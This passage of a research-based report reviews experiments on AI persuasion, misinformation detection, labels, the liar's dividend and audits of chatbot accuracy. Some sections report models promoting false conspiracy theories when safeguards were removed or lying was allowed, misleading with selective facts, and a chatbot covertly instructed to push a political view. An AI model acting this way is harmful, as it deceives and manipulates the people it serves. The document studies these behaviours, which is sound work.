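| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours. Many returned for another eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, which showed them what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, they still trailed the AI by about 4 points.

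The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to human speed and message length. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Producing many claims is much cheaper with an AI than with a person. At the debaters' base pay of £30 an hour, a typical 14-minute conversation costs £7 in wages, while the computing for an AI conversation costs pennies.

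The doctors therefore can't expect volunteers to match an opponent's AI at persuading strangers. The doctors may do better with their own patients. None of the participants in the experiments knew their persuader, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI may not outperform people whom the audience already trusts.

Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". False claims were associated with as much persuasion as true ones. If an audience can't recognise false claims and give them less weight, accuracy gives the honest side no advantage in persuading it.

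When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A false belief instilled by an AI may largely fade without correction, though the benefit of a correction may also fade.

### The same method for truth and for falsehood

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed that conversations with an AI could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory in their own words, and the AI argued against that particular version. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite a review of nine such trials with an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers normally vary.)

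The experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026) removed or changed one part of the method at a time. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did much worse than every other version. Halving the length of the AI's replies made no detectable difference. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them also made no detectable difference, so an honest group can be open about what its chatbot is for.

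These trials did not show whether the method works because the AI is right. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false. The first three experiments used different versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

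| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, the AI was on average about as good at spreading these beliefs as at reducing them, and the difference is small enough to be chance. People rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for a theory, perhaps because they had picked theories they found partly credible. But large changes were more common when it argued against one. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

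Instructing the AI to be accurate removed about two thirds of its effect when it promoted false theories and barely changed its effect when it argued against them. In about 15% of the conversations in which the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, and often argued against the theory instead. In the rest, it had to persuade with facts that were mostly true but selective or out of context, a technique called paltering. People still came to believe the theories somewhat more, so a filter that checks each sentence separately would miss some of the deception.

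Developers can build such a constraint into a model. In the fourth experiment, the instructions explicitly allowed lying. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead and lowered belief by 14 points. This constraint gives true claims an advantage over false ones only when the people spreading falsehoods use a model like GPT-5.2. The well's owner could choose a different model, or remove the safeguards from one that anyone can download.

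After talking with an AI that promoted a theory, participants learned that it had misled them and had a second AI conversation that rebutted its false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One corrective conversation therefore more than reversed the effect of one misleading conversation, a much lower ratio than Brandolini's ten to one.

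But the experiment removed the other difficulties of correcting a falsehood. The correcting AI knew what the first one had said and immediately reached everyone who had heard it, whereas the doctors would have no list of the article's readers. The correction also came with an admission from the researchers responsible for the deception, which the well's owner wouldn't give. Such an admission is probably more convincing than an accusation from a rival.

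Conversations with an AI can also affect what people share. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by at most 9 points. If people behaved this way online, they would do more to spread corrections than falsehoods. But the posts were hypothetical, and the participants were unsure about the theory at the start, so committed believers may behave differently.

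### Learning whether an AI is reliable

A single conversation gives people little chance to learn whether an AI deserves their trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), each participant discussed a series of questions about science, logic and probability with one AI throughout. Some participants had an AI that always argued for the right answer, while others had one that always argued for the wrong answer.

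Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned which AI was reliable. They followed it 67% of the time and followed the unreliable one, which was always wrong, 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable AI still persuaded people 48% of the time, and the reliable one did no better. Experience with an advisor therefore does little to protect people unless they also learn when it was wrong.

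A group can organise this for itself. The doctors' association could collect cases that its advisor misdiagnosed and send them to its members. This is harder for voters, because the right answer to a political question often becomes clear only after the vote, if at all.

### Corrections before the facts are in

Because the debunking conversations depend on evidence, they should work less well on events so recent that little evidence exists. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this after two shootings in the United States. They recruited 472 people within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and 1,042 people about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each participant held conspiratorial views about the relevant shooting.

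The conversations lowered belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with conversations about an unrelated topic. They lowered it by about 6 points more than a written list of the known facts, which would be much cheaper to produce. In the Trump experiment, where almost nothing was public about the gunman's motives, the AI used less evidence than in conversations about older theories, and more often urged caution, asked questions and recommended credible sources.

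A correction of this kind can make a false story less believable, but it doesn't provide a better one. The conversations did not raise trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because there was hardly any official explanation to trust. Someone who invents a motive can have a complete account ready the same evening. Checking involves delay as well as expense, and money can't always shorten the delay. A bank run or an election may be over before the facts are known.

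### Persuasion without a paid audience

All these experiments paid people for their attention. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under "enforced exposure". This setup leaves out one of the main costs of a real campaign, which has to get people's attention before it can change their minds.

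Velez and colleagues included this cost in their study. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

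| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the attitude scale and indistinguishable from it on the yes-or-no question. The chatbot seldom had an opening to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings.

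The rarity of covert arguments doesn't explain the whole gap. For participants who received one, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, when persuasion is strongest. But even among people who had an opening for a covert argument in the last 24 hours, the effect was less than a third of the open conversation's.

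Small effects can still matter if they reach everyone. On these estimates, covert argument directed at all users would change overall support as much as open conversations with about 5% of them. A company that controls a popular chatbot could make it argue covertly with one change to the chatbot's instructions, while a campaign would have to pay for each open conversation.

That company would also risk putting off users. Participants with the slanted chatbot were more likely to say that it seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, at about 0.12 standard deviations, but a more forceful version would presumably be easier to notice. Honest persuaders don't have to hide their aim, as the experiments with open disclosure showed, but they have the same problem of finding few relevant conversations. If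 a health agency wanted chatbots to mention vaccine safety, most conversations would be about something else.

Covert persuasion could be stronger than the experiment found, because Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade or give it biased sources. But other conditions made persuasion easier than usual, since few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

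In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that strong results in studies have not carried over to the real world, where there is no evidence of AI persuasion. Covert persuasion would be hard to detect, so this lack of evidence only weakly suggests that it isn't happening. But the lack of evidence is more consistent with the field experiment than with the idea that anyone with a persuasive AI can sway a population.

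The experiments also didn't test messages that compete at the same time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' work, the debaters and AI systems never argued with each other in front of the same person, and in Costello and colleagues' experiments, the correction began only after the false case had ended. In a real campaign, the doctors and the well's owner would address the same voters in the same week. Their messages might cancel out, or they might leave voters unsure whom to believe.

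One result suggests that doubt is easier to produce than confidence. In the preprint *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident, even when the AI was instructed to do so. People who already hold a view have less room to become surer of it, which may explain part of the difference. If the result holds more generally, an opponent who only wants people to distrust an election count has an easier task than the officials who want them to trust it.

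## Experiments on detection, labels and warnings

A group that can't answer every falsehood may try to stop falsehoods from reaching its members. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, a private filter recognises every lie. Real filters have to combine imperfect tools, such as people's own judgement, software that detects AI output, hidden marks and signed records in files, and fact-checks shown beside a claim.

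Most of these tools test whether AI made something, not whether it is false. A perfect detector of synthetic content would therefore discard an accurate AI summary of a sound clinical trial and keep a false rumour that the owner of the contaminated well wrote without AI.

### Judging by eye and ear

People are poor at recognising good AI video. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 short, silent clips, half of them real. Participants recognised 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had generated from written descriptions, and 79% of those that another model had made by animating a still picture. They mistook 36% of the real clips for AI. Designers had picked the best of several attempts for each AI clip, as a careful forger would. Each technique supplied only six clips, and Veo 3 is a 2025 model, so the figures are a rough guide to current video.

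AI-generated still images are easier to detect. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found a mean accuracy of 85% among 1,664 people who judged portraits, including fakes from two 2025 generators. However, two thirds of the portraits in the pool were fakes, so someone who always answered "AI" could expect to score about 67%. Accuracy fell with age, by about six percentage points per decade among people using phones.

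For voices, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) measured how well people recognised fakes while also watching a video.

| Material | AI items recognised | Real items recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Video from text descriptions (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 43% | 64% |
| Images (Kellogg Insight) | 76% | 74% |
| Voices, with a video playing (*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*) | 71% | 78% |

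Copies of a particular person's voice can be more convincing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

A group could pool its members' judgement. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied a Reddit forum where people examine suspicious media together, and its cautious conclusion is in its title. By the reasoning of the jury theorem, a simple vote helps only with items that most people judge correctly. Sarfraz and colleagues' participants recognised real nature footage only 48% of the time, so a large vote could easily have labelled it AI-generated. Discussion can do better than a vote if one member spots a decisive detail and points it out to the others.

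### Software that detects AI

Software is much better than people at recognising AI-written text. Some detectors learn from labelled examples which patterns of wording separate AI text from human text. Others measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since the words in AI text tend to be more predictable.

General-purpose AI models can now detect AI-written text too. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them, along with the commercial detector Pangram 4.1, on 36,427 documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Among 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One co-author works for Pangram, but the company hardly benefits from a finding that general-purpose models match its product.

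The test included 200 stories dating from after the detectors' training had ended, some of them by current models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy on these stories was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. Screening with GPT-6.1 Sol, which did about as well as Gemini, costs $27 per 1,000 documents, so the doctors' association could afford to check everything it circulates.

Detection works less well when a person and an AI both contribute to a text. In a smaller sample of texts in which AI had written up or polished a person's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 81% of cases, compared with 48% for ProseLens, a specialised detector. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as AI writing, since the lightest AI edits in one dataset changed only about 2% of the words.

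A strict definition of AI writing brings more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran two detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and less confident ones.

AI detectors that work well in English don't work well in every language. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81% of the human-written passages as AI-generated. An association of Kazakh doctors would be better off using no detector than using that one.

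Detectors for images and video usually learn from labelled examples as well and look for traces that generators leave behind. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, found that people were right 62% of the time in a Microsoft quiz with about 287,000 judgements. The technology news site TechSpot reported a 95% success rate for a detector that Microsoft was developing. That figure does not separate missed fakes from false alarms. It is also weak evidence about detecting current video, because some of the quiz's most convincing fakes came from an older family of generators.

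This progress only partly addresses Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's worry that AI makes lies harder to recognise, because the detectors identify AI-written prose without checking whether it is true.

The same skill threatens people who supply reliable information anonymously. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the writers of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. A hospital employee who has published a lot online might therefore hesitate to report a hidden death rate, even anonymously.

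### How much a flag reveals

How far a detector's results can be trusted depends on how much of the material is synthetic. Suppose a detector catches 95% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 items are synthetic, it flags 95 of them and 18 of the 900 human items, so about one in six flagged items is human. If 600 of the 1,000 are synthetic, it flags 570 of them and 8 of the 400 human items, so about one in 72 flagged items is human.

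Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide a realistic value between these two in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. After correcting for detectors' errors, they estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share ranged from about 12% on the web's most central sites to 28% on its least connected ones.

| Share of items that are synthetic | Items flagged per 1,000 | Flagged items that are human | Unflagged items that are synthetic |
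|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 113 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 24% | 243 | 6% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 578 | 1.4% | 7.1% |

As synthetic content spreads, a detector's flag becomes more likely to be correct, and a clean result becomes less likely to be. A human writer's risk of being falsely flagged stays at 2%.

None of these figures measures whether items are true. Suppose 600 of 1,000 items are synthetic, and 10% of the synthetic items and 5% of the human items are false. That makes 80 false items. Discarding everything the detector flags removes about 57 of them, but also about 521 true items, more than half of the accurate material. The share of items that are false falls only from 8% to 5.4%. A filter against AI content protects a group well only if synthetic content is much less accurate than human content, or if the group has plenty of accurate human sources left.

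### Watermarks and provenance records

Developers can also mark AI output when it is generated, so that people don't have to guess from its style whether AI made it. Veo 3, for example, embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID in its videos.

A simple watermark for text uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step, and makes the model choose more often from one of them, the favoured half. Someone with the key can then count the favoured words. A human text of 200 words will contain about 100 by chance. If a text that long contains 130, it is almost certainly watermarked, because fewer than 1 in 50,000 human texts would score that high.

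But someone can reword the text until only 110 words are favoured. About 9% of human texts would score at least that high, so the score no longer shows that AI wrote the text. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a deployed watermark, but *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) also lists paraphrasing as a weakness of watermarks. A missing watermark is also weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Even where a law requires companies to mark AI output, the well's owner could download a publicly available model and run it without the watermark.

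A provenance record is signed data about a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. A camera or a newsroom computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the file. Forging a record would require the private key.

Removing a record is much easier, for instance by taking a screenshot, and many genuine files never had one. A valid signature also does not show that the content is true, since a camera that signs its recordings can film a staged scene. The record is most useful to a reader who already knows which signers to trust. Once it is attached to a published file, any reader can check it, which makes it a public good.

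### AI fact-checks beside a claim

Fact-checks directly assess whether a claim is true, but they can also mislead. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on AI fact-checks with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. Participants saw the headlines with verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, with human fact-checks or with no fact-checks.

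ChatGPT classified 90% of the false headlines as false. It classified only 15% of the true headlines as true, 20% as false and the rest as unsure. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, put ChatGPT's overall accuracy at 52%, counting "unsure" as wrong.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Discernment fell by 4.5 percentage points among people who had to see the AI's verdicts, a drop that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. The harm was clearer when the AI failed to judge a headline correctly. Belief in true headlines that it labeled false fell by about 13 points, and belief in false headlines that it rated as uncertain rose by about 9.

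*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans that used GPT-5.1 with web search, a much newer model than ChatGPT 3.5. Participants rated their trust in a headline on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about it, and rated it again. The chatbots drew on either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets, along with professional fact-checking sites where possible. They gave correct verdicts on 80% to 91% of headlines.

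| | Change in trust after a correct verdict | Change in trust after an incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines, first experiment | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| True headlines, second experiment | +1.09 | −1.02 |
| False headlines, first experiment | −0.78 | +0.45 |
| False headlines, second experiment | −0.85 | +0.27 |

An incorrect verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Based on the first experiment's figures, and excluding inconclusive verdicts, a checker must be right about true headlines more than 51% of the time to raise average trust in them. GPT-5.1 was right far more often than that. When ChatGPT 3.5 gave a definite verdict on a true headline, it was right in only three cases out of seven, which may help explain why it didn't improve discernment.

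The chatbot's political slant made little difference. When participants in the second experiment could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one, but their trust in the headlines still mostly moved in the correct direction. A group that picks a chatbot to suit its politics may therefore get useful fact-checks, provided the chatbot consults accurate sources. The measured changes may be somewhat too large, because people rated each headline again right after a chatbot told them what to think of it.

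People who use a chatbot to detect fake news may not learn to do it without help. Conner-Simons's article *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a four-week study in which 67 participants were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news with a chatbot's assistance. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations built no lasting skill. An association that paid for an AI checker would have to keep paying for it to maintain its members' accuracy.

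### Labels and general warnings

Labeling content as AI-generated can make people believe it less, whether or not it is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) showed a representative sample of British adults the same text with or without a label saying AI had generated it. People who saw the label rated the text as less accurate, though the broader effects were limited. A group that discloses its use of AI could therefore lose credibility relative to one that hides it.

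He and colleagues describe two further side effects from earlier research. In the tainted truth effect, a mistaken warning lowers trust in accurate content. In the implied truth effect, people take a missing warning as a sign that a false item is true. Making a checker more cautious about issuing warnings reduces the tainted truth effect but leaves more false items without a warning.

Labels can still help when they are specific and correct. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) describes an experiment with fake videos of Joe Biden in which labels corrected viewers' beliefs, most of all among people who disliked him. Those viewers were presumably the most likely to believe he had said something outrageous.

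General warnings are less informative because they don't identify which items are false. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) cites research in which awareness of misinformation made accurate information seem less credible too. Training may avoid some of this harm if it teaches people to distinguish accurate information from misinformation. Kim and Kim note that lists of warning signs seem to do little, while practice with feedback can improve detection under some conditions.

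### The liar's dividend

If people know that AI can fake anything, a guilty person can claim that genuine evidence is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of making this claim.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal over a former politician's offensive remark. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the report misinformation. One version stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and another blamed political opponents.

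When people read about the scandal in text, the two versions of the claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, compared with no response. In one experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. The claims raised support among supporters, independents and even members of the other party.

The false claims mostly didn't help the politician when the evidence was on video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, which came from the version that blamed opponents and was tested just after the 2022 elections. Schiff and colleagues also found that a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim removed the gain, although the gain in that test was small. Making the false claims didn't lower trust in the media compared with staying silent.

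Politicians who call evidence fake may not gain much more than they would from an ordinary denial. In the experiment that compared these responses, claiming misinformation worked better than apologizing, but its advantage over a simple denial was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the liar's dividend may therefore be the usual benefit of denying an accusation, which existed long before AI.

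The finding about video is also becoming dated, because Schiff and colleagues ran these experiments in 2021 and 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available. In early 2024, Grohmann and colleagues studied the same question by showing 182 people in Germany a genuine video of an American politician slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. The false claim raised ratings of the politician's leadership by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale and made people more likely to think someone had manipulated the video.

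An apology is a weak baseline, however, because a politician who apologizes admits to being drunk at work. Only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points came from the belief that the video was fake. Much of the rest may reflect the damage done by confessing, and the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent.

The tactic can also fail in public. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that damaging footage was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the replies and found that people widely distrusted the claim. Some called on Ardol to stand by what he had said, and others pointed to his poor reputation.

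A private detector can tell the doctors that footage of the well's owner dumping waste is genuine, but the owner still benefits if other voters doubt it. Provenance records could settle the matter for everyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability, namely the chance of forgery that a careful viewer should still allow for when a genuine, unsigned recording has passed a detector. If p is the share of all recordings that are synthetic and m is the share of genuine recordings with a signed record, the detector from the earlier example gives

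0.05p / [0.05p + 0.98(1 − p)(1 − m)]

This assumes that forgers can't sign their fakes.

| Share of recordings that are synthetic | Doubt if no genuine recordings are signed | Doubt if 90% of genuine recordings are signed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 60% | 7% | 43% |

If the association signed its footage, the owner could hardly call it AI-generated. But a neighbour whose old phone can't sign recordings would become easier to dismiss, because a missing signature looks suspicious once most genuine recordings have one.

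## Audits of how accurate AI advisors are

Filters and fact-checks still leave people with reading to do, and many skip it by asking an AI advisor. Auditors test these advisors by asking them prepared questions and grading the answers. Audits since 2025 have found failure rates from about 4% to 45%. The rates vary largely because auditors ask different questions and define failure differently.

### Questions about the news

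The 45% figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The BBC led the study, in which 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists graded more than 3,000 answers. The main results cover 2,709 answers to 30 questions that all the broadcasters asked. These included where Elon Musk is from and whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator.

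The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of these answers, but a significant accuracy problem in only 20%. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers. Some answers cited no source, and others cited a page that didn't support the claim. Gemini raised the average a great deal, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three.

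The study's design may have added to the sourcing problems. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would give. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

Assistants did worst on stories that were still changing. Significant issues other than sourcing appeared in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. But the share of BBC-graded answers with a significant issue had fallen to 37%, from 51% in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. The EBU said in the press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

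*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a later audit that also drew on BBC journalism, found far fewer errors. It tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC reports published the same day in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 got 95.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini came last with 69.0%.

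The chatbots did better than in the EBU's study partly because the models were newer and partly because the test was multiple-choice. Without web search, they couldn't have read the day's news, but they still chose the right answer from five options 51% to 61% of the time. In a one-day test without the options, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower on average, and 11 to 13 points lower for the best systems. The multiple-choice test also didn't penalise a right answer with a bad citation, which the EBU's graders would have marked down.

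The answers this audit counted as errors weren't always false. The BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while an English-language industry site gave the commonly cited figure of 10–12%. One chatbot found the English site and answered 10%, which was marked wrong. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that all the chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The chatbots read Hindi well but often answered from English sources. An association of Hindi-speaking doctors could therefore pay as much as an English-speaking one for a less reliable advisor.

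AI tools also make mistakes on practical questions about rules and deadlines. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven AI tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting on the study, 13.9% of answers in October about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Accuracy varied by chatbot, with Claude giving wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

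Asking a question once can also miss errors that come and go. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated policies as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

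### Questions about false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chooses harder questions. It regularly audits major chatbots by testing them on false claims currently spreading online. It uses three kinds of prompt: an innocent question about a claim, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request for help spreading it.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, but that they had also stopped declining to answer questions.

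| | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The chatbots became more likely both to repeat a falsehood and to correct one. If refusals count as failures, as in the broader measure that NewsGuard (2025) also published, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. If refusals are excluded, the share of answers that were false rose from 26% to 35%. Which measure is right depends on what people do after a refusal. A doctor who opens a medical reference book loses only a minute, but someone who turns to a rumour site may end up worse informed than if the chatbot had tried to answer.

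NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots tested on 10 false claims in January 2026 gave false answers just over 28% of the time. NewsGuard tested the same chatbots again in May but did not include an overall rate in its announcement, and the full report is available only to people who fill in a form.

These rates overstate the risk to someone who asks in good faith, such as a family doctor, who has no reason to write the third kind of prompt. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends its prompts as reflecting how people use chatbots, since some users want their beliefs confirmed and others want propaganda. That justifies testing for misuse, but a buyer would want separate results for each kind of prompt. NewsGuard also sells data for training AI models and limiting what they say, so it benefits commercially when chatbots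 do badly.

The results for individual chatbots are less certain than the averages because each chatbot answers only 30 prompts per audit, three for each of ten claims. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time in August 2025 and Gemini 16.67%, a difference of only two answers. Perplexity corrected every false claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims almost half the time a year later, a decline too large to dismiss as chance.

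Leading questions can cause errors even when the user means no harm. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in some of their questions about American and Canadian news, as someone who half remembered a story might. The first column below shows accuracy on the ordinary questions from all six regions.

| | Ordinary questions | Questions with a false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% |
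| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% |

If one in ten of a doctor's questions contained a false detail, these figures would put Grok 4's overall accuracy at about 92.5% and GPT-5's at about 78%, widening the gap between them from 10 points to 14. Noticing the false detail didn't guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged just 59% but answered the most questions correctly, because its searches often found the right facts anyway.

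Chatbots can make these mistakes even when the questions are neutral. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots such questions about new false claims and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Many involved pictures and video. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok and ChatGPT all accepted an AI-generated image of Earth as a real one from the Artemis II Moon mission. Some errors disappeared after Full Fact published a fact-check, but others persisted. Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested older models and had used the developer API instead of the apps most people use.

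### Whether answers match their sources

A cautious user can check an advisor's citations, but this helps only if the cited pages support the answer. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery tested whether they do for the AI summaries Google shows above ordinary search results. They entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 summaries. An AI model split these into single claims and compared each one with the cited pages.

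Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked proper support. For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the claim; for 2.7%, at least one cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed about it. The researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim they might have, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

Summaries contained about 13 claims on average. If unsupported claims had been spread at random, about 22% of summaries would have had none, but 42% had none, so the unsupported claims were concentrated in fewer summaries. Health had the highest share of supported claims, about 95%, but the sample included only 74 health summaries.

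Medical summaries can still be hard to check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) identified 24,060 statements in Google's AI Overviews on medical questions but could reach a verdict on only about half. The rest either had no citation or might have drawn on a page that the researchers couldn't retrieve. In one case, the summary a woman received included an instruction to keep a child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. A worried parent probably wouldn't notice such an addition, though a doctor might.

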